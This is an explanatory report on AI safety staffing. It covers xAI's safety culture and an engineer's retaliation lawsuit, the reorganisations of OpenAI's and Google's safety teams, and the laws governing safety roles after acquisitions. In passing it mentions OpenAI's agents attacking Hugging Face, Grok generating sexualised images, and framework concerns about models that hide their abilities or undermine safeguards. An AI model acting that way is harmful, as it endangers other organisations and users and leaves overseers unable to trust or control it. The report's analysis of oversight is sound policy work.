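Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that in 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 workplace injuries at SpaceX, including amputations and one death. The injuries had not previously been made public, so shared responsibility for safety did not ensure disclosure. Some employees blamed a lax safety culture. SpaceX has defended its record and says it provides extensive safety training. Without the number of hours worked, the injury count cannot be used to tell whether SpaceX is more dangerous than similar employers.

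Failures also affect the companies differently. SpaceX loses the rocket and perhaps a customer's satellite when a launch ends in an explosion, but xAI gained users while Grok was producing millions of sexualised images. Average daily downloads of its app from 1 to 19 January 2026 were 72% higher than in the same days of December, according to figures that Siddiqui and colleagues cite, though a new model may account for some of the increase. An engineer at SpaceX who delays a launch over a faulty valve is protecting the company's money, whereas an engineer at xAI who had delayed the image tool might have seemed to be losing it customers.

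If safety is everyone's job, everyone must also be able to object without fear. Field's second source said people at xAI survived by "shutting up and doing what Elon wants". Musk could answer this with records showing which releases ordinary engineers stopped or delayed for safety reasons, and what happened to those engineers afterwards.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

One former employee, Devin Kim, has made a complaint of this kind under his own name. He joined xAI in 2024 as one of the first members of its post-training team, according to BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. In post-training, developers shape how a finished language model answers people. Kim had worked on safety projects at Scale AI, which supplies training data, and xAI promoted him to a leading position within months.

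The engineer lost his job in September 2025. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and SpaceX in Santa Clara County, California, according to Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026). He accuses them of retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law and asks for an unspecified sum.

Kim's main target is Jimmy Ba, the xAI co-founder who supervised him. Kim alleges that Musk told the company to follow the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored this and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns* gives more of the allegations:

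- Ba told Kim that "AI will kill us all anyway" and indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed badly.
- Ba tried to avoid tests required by European law by misdescribing a model called Grok Code 1, and Musk eventually had to intervene.
- Kim planned to present his safety findings to the company's leaders in the week of 15 September, but Ba called him in first and said they should part ways.

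These are one side's claims. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the suit, and by early October 2026 no ruling or settlement had become public. Reports also differ on when Kim left xAI. Mint says he worked there until October 2025, while Claims Journal and Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) say he was dismissed in September.

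Kim filed three days before SpaceX's planned listing, when bad publicity could do the company most harm. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had announced him as its president shortly before. He has a professional interest in the subject and a financial interest in the outcome, though neither makes his account false. If the case goes ahead, he will face questions under oath, unlike an anonymous source, and the court can order the companies to hand over their messages.

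Kim portrays Musk as wanting safety tests that a subordinate refused to carry out, while The Verge's second source, an anonymous employee, describes him as hostile to safety. Both may be partly right if Musk wanted xAI to obey the law and test for serious dangers but disliked limits on offensive or sexual content. That would fit his statements that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal but, in the United States, would allow some nudity of imaginary adults.

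Kim's allegations suggest that an organisation chart can be a poor guide to how a company handles safety. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, describes Ba as the co-founder who led research and safety. If Kim is right, the senior leader in charge of safety at xAI for much of 2025 was the main obstacle to it.

### Which events came before the SpaceX merger

| Event | Date | Timing relative to SpaceX's purchase of xAI |
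|---|---|---|
| xAI acquires X | 28 March 2025 | Ten months before |
| xAI asks staff to accept work with sexual material | Spring 2025 | About nine months before |
| Kim loses his job | September 2025 | More than four months before |
| Three senior safety employees announce their exits | Early December 2025 | About two months before |
| The wave of sexualised images begins | Late December 2025 | Five weeks before |
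| The Verge's first source leaves | January or early February 2026 | Unclear |
| Ba announces his exit | 10 February 2026 | Eight days after |
| Musk presents four areas, none of them safety | 11 February 2026 | Nine days after |

SpaceX's purchase could explain Kim's dismissal, the tiny safety team and the flood of images only if managers were already preparing for the deal months earlier. Twitter's ethics team reportedly had to pause its work before Musk took over, but Twitter's staff knew about that sale for six months. No published account describes similar preparations at xAI in 2025.

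The merger with X came early enough to have contributed and may have made it easier to build Grok's image tools into X, but Musk already controlled both companies and could have ordered that without a merger. The Post's sources put more weight on his return to xAI after he left his government job in May 2025. He was in the office constantly, sometimes overnight, and promoted a new measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok. Grok lagged far behind ChatGPT in the app stores. As with Google's Bard, pressure from a more popular rival explains the timing better than a change of owner.

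The SpaceX merger probably changed the workforce more than it changed the safety rules. Six of xAI's twelve founders had left by 11 February 2026. A month later, only two co-founders remained, and Musk said that xAI "wasn't built right" the first time and that he was rebuilding it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). In *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, Wayt counts more than 50 researchers and engineers who left after the deal.

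Musk said he had let some people go in the reorganisation to speed up the work. Others left to start companies, which the merger made easier to afford because xAI's shareholders reportedly received $250 billion in new shares. Any lucrative sale can give experienced staff the money to leave, even if the buyer wants to keep them, and they take their knowledge of a model's weaknesses with them.

### What SpaceX told investors

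A company that sells shares to the public must describe the main risks to its business, so SpaceX had to write about Grok's problems when it listed. In a draft from April 2026, it warned that inquiries into sexual images of children and of people who had not consented could lead to lawsuits and "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past", as quoted in The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). The company also named European, Californian and New York AI laws as risks to xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

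SpaceX also listed some of Grok's features as risks. In a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*, the company says the "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode are designed to give less reserved answers. These risks therefore came from products working as intended, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's account of occasional faults.

*SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that by December 2025 SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible losses in lawsuits, partly because of complaints about Grok's images. Ten more safety specialists, at an assumed $1 million a year each, would have cost about 2% of that reserve a year. xAI could have afforded to hire them, though they might not have prevented the images, given how little the existing warnings achieved.

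Such warnings tell investors what could go wrong, but a company can give them in full without employing anyone to prevent it. Some shareholders wanted to know more about the staff. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter in which SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX had not mentioned Musk's statement in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". The group's main concern was whether xAI was still worth what SpaceX's accounts implied. But investors worried about a company's value have a reason to ask who has left, which could help safety staff whose work protects that value. Musk, with more than 80% of the votes, could ignore a request for change more easily than a lawsuit over a misleading document.

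### Hiring after the scandal

xAI began recruiting for its AI safety team after the scandal over the images. By early February 2026 it had advertised several new safety jobs and a manager's post for dealing with the police. One of the new employees would build models to detect abuse, spam and threats to children. This is closer to trust and safety work than to testing whether Grok can help someone make a weapon, and it deals with the kind of harm that had just brought in the regulators.

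The advertisements appeared just before the reorganisation in which Musk named no safety area, and before the exits that followed the SpaceX merger. They show that xAI meant to hire, but not how many people it hired or whether any of them could delay a release. In May xAI was among the companies due to give the US government early access to their models. Government testers could find dangers that xAI's staff had missed, but xAI would still need people who could fix the problems.

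## OpenAI and Google reorganise their safety teams, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both employ many more safety staff than xAI did in 2025. Neither laboratory changed owners between 2024 and 2026, but both reorganised their safety staff. OpenAI broke up three teams and, according to a newspaper report that the company disputes, a fourth. Google decided to move about 90 people from DeepMind to its policy department. In October 2025 OpenAI changed its legal form, and the attorneys general of two states made it promise to put safety before profit. The later treatment of its teams is a test of how far such promises affect decisions made below board level.

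| OpenAI team | Date of change | Its job | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Finding ways to control AI far more capable than people | Dispersal among other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Advising on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI | Dispersal |
| Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Keeping the company to its stated mission | Dispersal of six or seven people |
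| All safety teams | July 2026 | Testing models and designing safeguards | A new supervisor, who also runs research |
| Preparedness | End of July 2026 | Assessing catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them | Separate leads for each risk; OpenAI says the team still exists |

### Two teams that ended in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher. The team had four years to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Researchers in this field learn mostly by training and testing models, so they can do little without computing power.

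OpenAI's promise to the team was weaker than it sounded because it covered only a fifth of the computing power the company had in July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 400 two years later, the team's 20 units would have shrunk from a fifth of the total to a twentieth without breaking the promise. OpenAI also published no timetable, so it could have held back most of the computing power until the fourth year.

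Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it, and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had "a lot more to do". OpenAI dissolved the team that month and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

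By these accounts, the team had lost its influence over how the company spent its resources well before OpenAI dropped the team's name. Nobody could enforce the promise, which OpenAI had made in an announcement on its website. Employees were best placed to notice a breach, but they could only ask again or resign.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024, and the company moved his staff to other teams. He wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading laboratory, nor the world was ready for AGI. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He left partly because he wanted fewer limits on what he could publish, which suggests that the team had lost some of its independence even though OpenAI's leaders apparently agreed with its conclusions.

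### What two states demanded in 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later set up a profit-making company that it controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to separate the two. The non-profit would have concentrated on philanthropy, with no explicit role in AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the plan. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathleen Jennings and Rob Bonta, could challenge any change because OpenAI's assets belonged to a charity. Bonta investigated for about a year and a half.

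Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's profit-making arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. Jennings issued a formal statement of no objection, and Bonta agreed not to oppose the plan in court. The foundation got about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion, according to KPBS (2025). Its power does not depend on that percentage, because it alone can appoint and remove the company's directors, according to a legal summary on Mondaq (2025). The restructuring therefore left largely the same people in charge of OpenAI.

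In return, the two states obtained 20 concessions, by the count of Not For Private Gain (2026). These matter most for safety work:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Mission only | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' money |
| Safety and Security Committee | A committee of the foundation's board can review the development of models and stop a release |
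| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board |
| Access | The foundation can use the company's models and tools and speak to its employees |
| Notice | Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance |

The first condition, in the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), bars its directors from considering losses to shareholders when they make safety decisions. Not For Private Gain considers it the most important of the 20. Suppose testers find that a finished model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen, and that a fix would take six weeks and cost $500 million in lost sales. OpenAI's directors may not weigh that loss to shareholders against the risk, as the directors of an ordinary company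 could.

OpenAI's directors still have room to argue about what its mission requires. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that a quick release serves humanity, or that the mission will fail if OpenAI runs short of money. The directors also decide, at least at first, whether a question is about safety.

The committee's power to stop a release was not entirely new. OpenAI's board had created the committee in May 2024, the month Superalignment ended, and had said that September that the committee could delay releases. The board could also withdraw that power, but the conditions made it a promise to two state governments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), citing Jennings's statement, reports that the committee has the right to "oversee and review" OpenAI's technology and to block a new product. Under that statement, the committee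 can also demand safeguards for a model that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it to release.

Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the rules on directors and notice. When OpenAI restructured, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. A director on both boards would have had to overrule a release that he or she had just approved. At least two of them must stop serving on both boards by the end of October 2026. Two is few for a board of that size, but one must be the committee's chair, whose vote matters most for safety.

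Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the foundation's control was "illusory" because the non-profit had never imposed its values on the business. The non-profit board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 supports his doubts more than it counters them, because Altman was back within five days and most of the directors who had removed him left. CalMatters, whose article KPBS carried, asked OpenAI how it would keep the foundation independent and got no reply.

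There is little evidence of how the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays. He would not say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its discussions. Even if the committee has never used its power, the expectation that it will might restrain managers, but outsiders cannot tell whether managers take the power seriously.

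### Mission Alignment and the head of safety

Less than four months later, in February 2026, OpenAI reorganised again, dissolving the Mission Alignment team and moving its six or seven members to other teams. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, reports that OpenAI called the change routine and did not say which teams they had joined. Achiam, who had led the team, was to study how AI would change the world and to work with Jason Pruet, an OpenAI physicist. It was unclear whether he would have any staff.

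Panda describes the breakup of Mission Alignment as the second time OpenAI had disbanded a core safety team, after Superalignment. That count omits AGI Readiness, and the description may make Mission Alignment sound more technical than it was. When Altman created Achiam's post in September 2024, he described the job as working across the company to get its culture and everything else right for the mission. A team with that job doesn't test models or approve launches. Losing it probably affected OpenAI's ability to find dangers less than the changes in July did.

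Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, then left. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 and taken over the post in 2024, and his work included tests for dangerous abilities. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, cites a Wired report that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Engadget's Jackson Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, says Heidecke's role would go to an executive in charge of both research and safety. But according to Stan, OpenAI was still looking for a permanent replacement for Heidecke, so it had kept his post and added a layer of management above it.

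There is a reasonable case for the merger. Safety researchers need early access to the newest models and enough chips, which Leike's team said it lacked. A manager who runs both departments can provide these without the departments having to negotiate. Glaese also knows the subject, having worked at DeepMind on making chatbots follow rules.

But she also has to settle disputes between the safety and research staff. If a safety researcher wants to hold a model back for another month and the research staff want to move on, she can decide the matter without it going any higher. If each group had its own head, the dispute would more likely have gone to the chief executive, and more senior people would have heard the objection. According to Stan, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety staff under a research leader.

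### Does the Preparedness team still exist?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Senior staff in existing teams took over its areas, with different people responsible for biology and for cyberattacks, and nobody appears to have lost their job. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of selling shares to the public. It came weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

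OpenAI rejected the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article. The spokesperson said that strong research leaders were in charge of cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of better AI. All of them reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety". The Next Web put the denial at the top of the article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. It added that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Dent and others repeated the original story, but they also relied on the Financial Times, so their articles are not independent evidence.

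Both sides agree that each main risk at OpenAI has its own lead, who reports to the head of safety. They disagree about whether these people still make up a team, which is partly a disagreement about what "team" means. Specialists who share a manager could call themselves a team, but a newspaper could equally say that a team has gone when it no longer has its own head, budget and joint meetings.

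In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness at $555,000 a year plus shares. In the August reply, the spokesperson named the head of safety and the three subjects below her, but no head of Preparedness. That fits the newspaper's version somewhat better but doesn't prove it, since a spokesperson might not list every job in a short statement to a reporter.

The three subjects that the spokesperson listed match the three categories tracked in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the document that sets out how the company handles severe risks. A lead who works only on biology can hire biologists and build better tests than a generalist could. The *Preparedness Framework* also names dangers that OpenAI was still learning to measure, such as models that work for long periods without supervision, hide their abilities or undermine safeguards. None of these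 clearly belongs to any of the three leads.

A divided team can also miss a danger that only appears when someone combines its results. Suppose a new model is slightly better than the last at both planning biological experiments and breaking into computers. The biology lead may find the first change too small to matter, and the cyber lead may think the same of the second. Someone who saw both results might worry about a user who wants to steal a laboratory's data and use it. Constantin's main complaint is that no single team now has the whole picture.

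Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff reviews the test results and advises the company's leaders before a release. Jain can also compare what her leads tell her. But the group considers finished reports, so it depends on what the specialists chose to test. The old team could notice a gap earlier and design a test for it.

### Did the conditions of 2025 apply?

None of the conditions that the two states publicised requires OpenAI to keep a particular team, employ a minimum number of safety staff or give the person who leads them a certain rank. Even Twitter's privacy order required the company to put a qualified employee in charge of its privacy programme.

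OpenAI must notify Delaware of significant changes in corporate governance. Lawyers normally use that phrase for boards, voting rights and company charters, so a change in who supervises the safety researchers probably falls outside it. The attorneys general meet OpenAI's senior staff four times a year and the foundation's board twice a year. They can ask about the safety teams at these meetings, but asking about a change after it happens gives them much less power than a right to object beforehand.

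The mission-only rule comes closer. It covers safety and security issues across OpenAI's business, and the decision to split up the people who assess catastrophic risks looks like such an issue. If the company's directors had voted on it, they could not lawfully have considered whether a leaner company would fetch a higher price on the stock market. But the rule governs how directors decide, and managers seem to have made the 2026 changes. Mark Chen announced the July merger in a memo to staff. An executive who streamlines the safety teams to please future shareholders may not break the rule, as long as the question never reaches the board.

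The directors could close this gap themselves by requiring board approval for any major change to the safety teams. Managers would then have to explain such a change in terms of the mission, and the explanation would go into the board's minutes, which an attorney general could ask to see.

Kolter's committee has the strongest claim to have been involved in the July changes, because it can review how OpenAI develops its models, and the quality of that work depends on who does it. There is no public record of whether the committee discussed the changes before managers made them. It has no laboratory of its own, so it relies on others to tell it when a model is too dangerous to release. Since July, a warning about biological risks has had to pass from a specialist lead to Jain and then to Glaese, who also runs research, before it reaches the top of the company by the ordinary route. The foundation's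 right to speak to employees offers a way around those managers, but only if the committee knows whom to ask.

The states protected the decision to release a model much better than the work that informs it. That was a natural choice for lawyers, since a team's quality is hard to judge in court. But OpenAI can still weaken the committee without changing its powers, intentionally or not, by letting that work deteriorate.

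### Google moves its team out of DeepMind

In its 2026 reorganisation, Google, unlike OpenAI, kept its safety team together and moved it further from the models. The team of about 90 tested Google's Gemini models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Google scheduled the team's move to its policy department, called global affairs, for early September.

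The change was part of a wider effort to bring DeepMind under closer control. On 5 August Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily running of the laboratory from Demis Hassabis, who had once tried to keep it independent of Google. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that "we have to accelerate all this work", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports delays in releasing models, and quotes an engineer who said that Google usually reacts to poor results with a "huge reorg". If that engineer is right, the responsibility team may have been affected by a reorganisation that had other aims.

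Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarises an internal e-mail and message-board discussions seen by The Wall Street Journal. Some of the team's members worried that they would see less of what Gemini's developers were doing and so would not know which questions to ask. They also feared for the independence of their research. Several asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. DIGITIMES also reports a concern that the team would be worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models.

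Google may have refused the requests to stay because it wanted to keep the team whole. If the best-connected people can stay behind, a relocation soon splits the team up. But a specialist who asked to stay near the models and was turned down has a good reason to look for work at another laboratory, so Google could keep the team's name and budget and still lose much of its knowledge.

Google answered that many of its teams work on safety, and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would help them inform the safety of its products. It had also cited closeness in April 2024, when it moved responsible AI researchers into DeepMind to be nearer the models. Both claims could be true, because a team that sits near the people building Gemini is far from the people who write Google's rules, and vice versa. But within two and a half years Google had apparently decided that being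 close to the people who write the rules mattered more, and it did not explain why in its statement.

Helen King, DeepMind's vice-president for responsibility, offered assurances about the team's computing power, headcount and freedom to publish, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), which relays an article in Quartz. These assurances address real risks, as the Superalignment team's shortage of chips had shown, but they do less to address what the staff said they feared. A team could keep all its people and chips and still learn only a week before launch that Gemini's developers had changed how the model uses other software.

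### What a policy department can and cannot give

A team testing a model for biological risks before release needs a nearly finished version, ideally one that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests, so that testers can see what information it can provide. They ask it hundreds of questions, have experts grade the answers and compare the results with the previous model's. If they find a serious problem, they must persuade the developers to retrain the model or add a filter, then test again. All of this has to happen in the last weeks before launch. Testers who work alongside the developers hear informally that a new version is coming, but those in another department may have to file a request for it.

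Their old position also gave them access to DeepMind's management. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, King co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council with Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer. The council reviewed DeepMind's research, projects and partnerships. It could survive the move, but it would be odd for a body whose expert staff report to the lobbyists to review DeepMind's projects.

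A policy department has some advantages. Gemini runs in Google's search engine, phones and office software, and a department that serves the whole company can track the model in all of them, while a laboratory tends to lose interest once a model has shipped. The department's knowledge of the law can also help ethics staff win disputes they would otherwise lose. The new managers have no model to ship, so in principle they have less reason than DeepMind's managers to resent a delay.

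But the same department also tells governments that Google's models are safe and tries to shape the laws that govern them. A test showing that Gemini can help to make a weapon would be useful to legislators who want stricter rules, so a lobbyist arguing against those rules might want to delay its publication. The lobbyist could do this without suppressing the result, by asking for more checks until the vote had passed. King's assurance about publication is therefore the most important of the three. It is also the easiest for outsiders to verify, since they can see whether papers with unwelcome results keep appearing.

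Google has had ethics reviewers in this department before. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that the company's Responsible Innovation team worked in the compliance office within global affairs until January 2024. The team had real influence until Google rushed to compete with ChatGPT, so reviewers can be effective in this department. But the precedent is only a partial guide, because the team mostly reviewed other teams' plans and did not need to run demanding tests on an unreleased model.

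### Dispersal and relocation compared

OpenAI's specialists should find it easier than Google's to get access to models, because they work among researchers and under an executive who controls both groups. But each of them is also easier to overrule. A biology lead who disagrees with Glaese is largely alone, whereas 90 people who reach the same conclusion are hard to ignore, and if their manager does ignore them, one of them will probably tell a journalist. Messages from Google's staff had reached the Wall Street Journal before the move took place.

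Which arrangement is better depends on the kind of danger. Tests for weapons risks have to happen before a release, and a late start can make them useless, so Google's move probably does the most harm to this part of the team's work. Research on how chatbots affect their users draws much of its evidence from products that millions of people already use, and a department that deals with the whole company may get that evidence more easily than a laboratory would. Google could have left the testers in DeepMind and moved only the researchers who study users, but it moved both groups and turned down the individuals who asked to stay.

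Relocating a team is also easier to undo than disbanding it. Google has moved ethics staff twice since the start of 2024, and could return its team to DeepMind with another memo. OpenAI could not rebuild Superalignment that way, because the team's leaders went to other companies and its members took up other work. Dispersed specialists become harder to reassemble the longer they spend on new tasks, and OpenAI has not said where Mission Alignment's staff went.

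Without revealing anything secret about its models, either company could show that its safety work survived the reorganisation. For each release, it would have to publish when testers first received the model, when the model shipped, and whether the testers' findings changed anything before release. If Google's testers had six weeks with each model before September 2026 and have two weeks afterwards, the staff were right about access, regardless of any change in their headcount.

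## Which rules protect safety work from a new owner

The conditions that two states set for OpenAI protect decisions about releasing a model better than they protect the staff who test it. Most other rules have a similar gap. Some require a company to fill a particular job, while others only require it to write a document such as a safety plan. Both requirements usually still apply after a sale of shares, because the company remains the same legal entity. The new owner can rewrite a plan but cannot lawfully abolish a job that the law requires, though it may be able to dismiss the person who holds that job.

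| Rule | What it requires | Who can remove the person in charge | Does it bind a buyer? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU privacy law (GDPR), Article 38 | A data protection officer | The company, but not for doing the job | Yes | National privacy regulators |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 41 | A compliance function | The company, if its management body approves | Yes | European Commission |
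| California's SB 53 | A published safety plan and reports | Not covered | Yes, if it buys the whole company | The state's attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, plus registration | Not covered | Yes, if it buys the whole company | The state's attorney general |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Named responsibilities and enough resources | The company | Only while the company stays signed up | European Commission, through the AI Act |
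| Public benefit corporation | A stated public purpose | Not covered | Until the owners vote to drop it | Large shareholders |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees who elect directors | The trustees choose their own successors | Depends on the terms of the sale | Anthropic and some shareholders |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company | No | Nobody |

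### Jobs that European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many companies to appoint a data protection officer, who checks how they use personal data. Any company whose main business involves monitoring people regularly and on a large scale must have one. Article 38 requires the company to involve the officer "properly and in a timely manner" in every issue that concerns personal data. The company must also give the officer resources and access to the data, and may not tell the officer how to do the job. The officer reports to the highest level of management. Many of the ethics staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had no such rights.

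EU law forbids a company to dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for doing the job, but it allows dismissal for other reasons. A buyer can therefore remove a critic and describe the removal as part of a reorganisation. German law largely prevents this. If a company is required to have a data protection officer, it can dismiss that person only for a serious reason, and the protection lasts for a year after the officer leaves the post.

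A German engineering company, Leistritz, tested this rule in 2018 when it dismissed its data protection officer, who was also its head of legal affairs. The company said it was outsourcing both jobs. German courts held that a reorganisation was not a serious enough reason to dismiss her. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that EU law allows a country to give officers this extra protection. If the head of Twitter's ethics team had held such a post in Germany, the new owner could not have dismissed them just to save money.

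In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the CJEU ruled that national law may not protect a data protection officer from dismissal if the officer is unqualified or has a conflict of interest. An officer has a conflict if their other work includes deciding why and how the company uses personal data. A similar rule for AI safety might have stopped OpenAI from putting one executive in charge of both research and safety.

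Twitter's chief privacy officer, who was also its data protection officer, resigned in November 2022, and the company reportedly named an acting replacement within days. But it had no legal reason to replace the head of its ethics team, and that post disappeared.

A buyer can still weaken the data protection officer's role without breaking the law. The GDPR lets a corporate group share one officer, as long as every part of the group can easily reach that person. A large company could therefore buy a start-up and replace its officer with the buyer's own, who may know much less about the start-up's products.

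The Digital Services Act is closer to what Twitter's ethics team did. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Services Act* (2025). Article 41, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, requires these companies to have a compliance function with enough authority and resources to do its work. Its officers must make sure that the company identifies and reports the risks its service creates, including discrimination and effects on elections. They also organise the yearly outside audit. *DSA Recital 99* explains that platforms need a separate function because their systems are complex and pose risks to society. Elon Musk holds more or less the opposite view, that safety should be everyone's job rather than a department's.

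According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the head of the function reports directly to the company's management body, and the company cannot remove the head without that body's prior approval. This protects the head from a product manager who objects to their work, but much less from a new owner, who can usually choose the members of the management body. When Musk bought Twitter, he became its only director. X runs its European service through an Irish company with its own directors, but X ultimately controls who they are.

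The approval rule means that the directors must make the decision themselves and cannot later say they knew nothing about it. But Article 41 doesn't set a minimum number of staff, so a function with one officer can be lawful.

### AI laws that mostly require documents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level only the largest models reach. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. The plan must describe how the company will ensure that its staff carry it out, but the law does not require a safety team or protect the job of whoever leads one.

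If a laboratory's plan gives its safety staff a say in launch decisions, a new owner must change the plan to take that say away. If the change is significant, the owner must publish the new plan and its reasons within 30 days. This is more than OpenAI or Google had to do before they reorganised their safety staff, although the law would apply to such a reorganisation only if it affected something in the plan.

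A sale can bring a laboratory under stricter rules. The $500 million threshold applies to the combined revenue of companies under the same control, so a small laboratory that has trained a large enough model may cross the threshold as soon as a large company buys it.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, to a federal agency or to managers who can investigate it. Large developers must provide an anonymous way to report inside the company. Devin Kim, who says xAI dismissed him for raising safety concerns, lost his job a few months before these rules took effect and is suing under older California law. The protection would have done little for Twitter's ethics team, because a new owner who closes a whole department to save money is not necessarily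 retaliating against anyone.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most of an ethics team's work. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that ranks women's job applications lower, or a chatbot that turns photos of people into fake nudes, would not normally qualify. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than two years' pay for the head of Preparedness job OpenAI advertised in 2025.

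New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires a similar safety plan. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and large developers must also register with a new state office and disclose who owns them. If the office keeps its records current, it will learn of a change of owner and can ask about the safety plan. But the disclosure rule does not let the state block a sale or attach conditions to it.

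Both laws work best when someone buys a whole company. SB 53 places its duties on whoever trained the model, so a buyer that acquires only a finished model and hires a few of its developers may not have those duties. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by treating anyone who acquired all the rights to a model as its developer.

Illinois's SB 315 deals with annual audits. An audit can protect safety staff indirectly, because the company needs someone to explain its tests to the auditors and show that it ran them. But Ernst & Young's resignation as Twitter's assessor exposed the loss of privacy staff only after they had left, and an annual audit may come too late to keep a team together.

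The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring safety staff. Developers that sign its safety chapter, which covers the most powerful models, promise to say who is responsible for managing severe risks at each level of the company, and who checks that work independently. They also promise to give these people enough staff, money and computing power. Such a promise might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, which could not get the chips it wanted.

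xAI is a discouraging example, however. It agreed in the summer of 2025 to sign the safety chapter, in a year when its AI safety team had only two or three members for most of the time. The code leaves room to argue about how many people are enough. A new owner can also withdraw the company's signature, but would then have to prove in some other way that it meets the AI Act, the EU law behind the code. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking that law's rules on general-purpose models.

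### What a company's structure can protect

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business has been one since 2025. The directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Twitter's directors had to seek the best price once they had decided to sell, but the directors of a public benefit corporation could turn down a higher offer from a buyer that planned to close the safety team, and they would have a good legal defence if shareholders challenged the decision.

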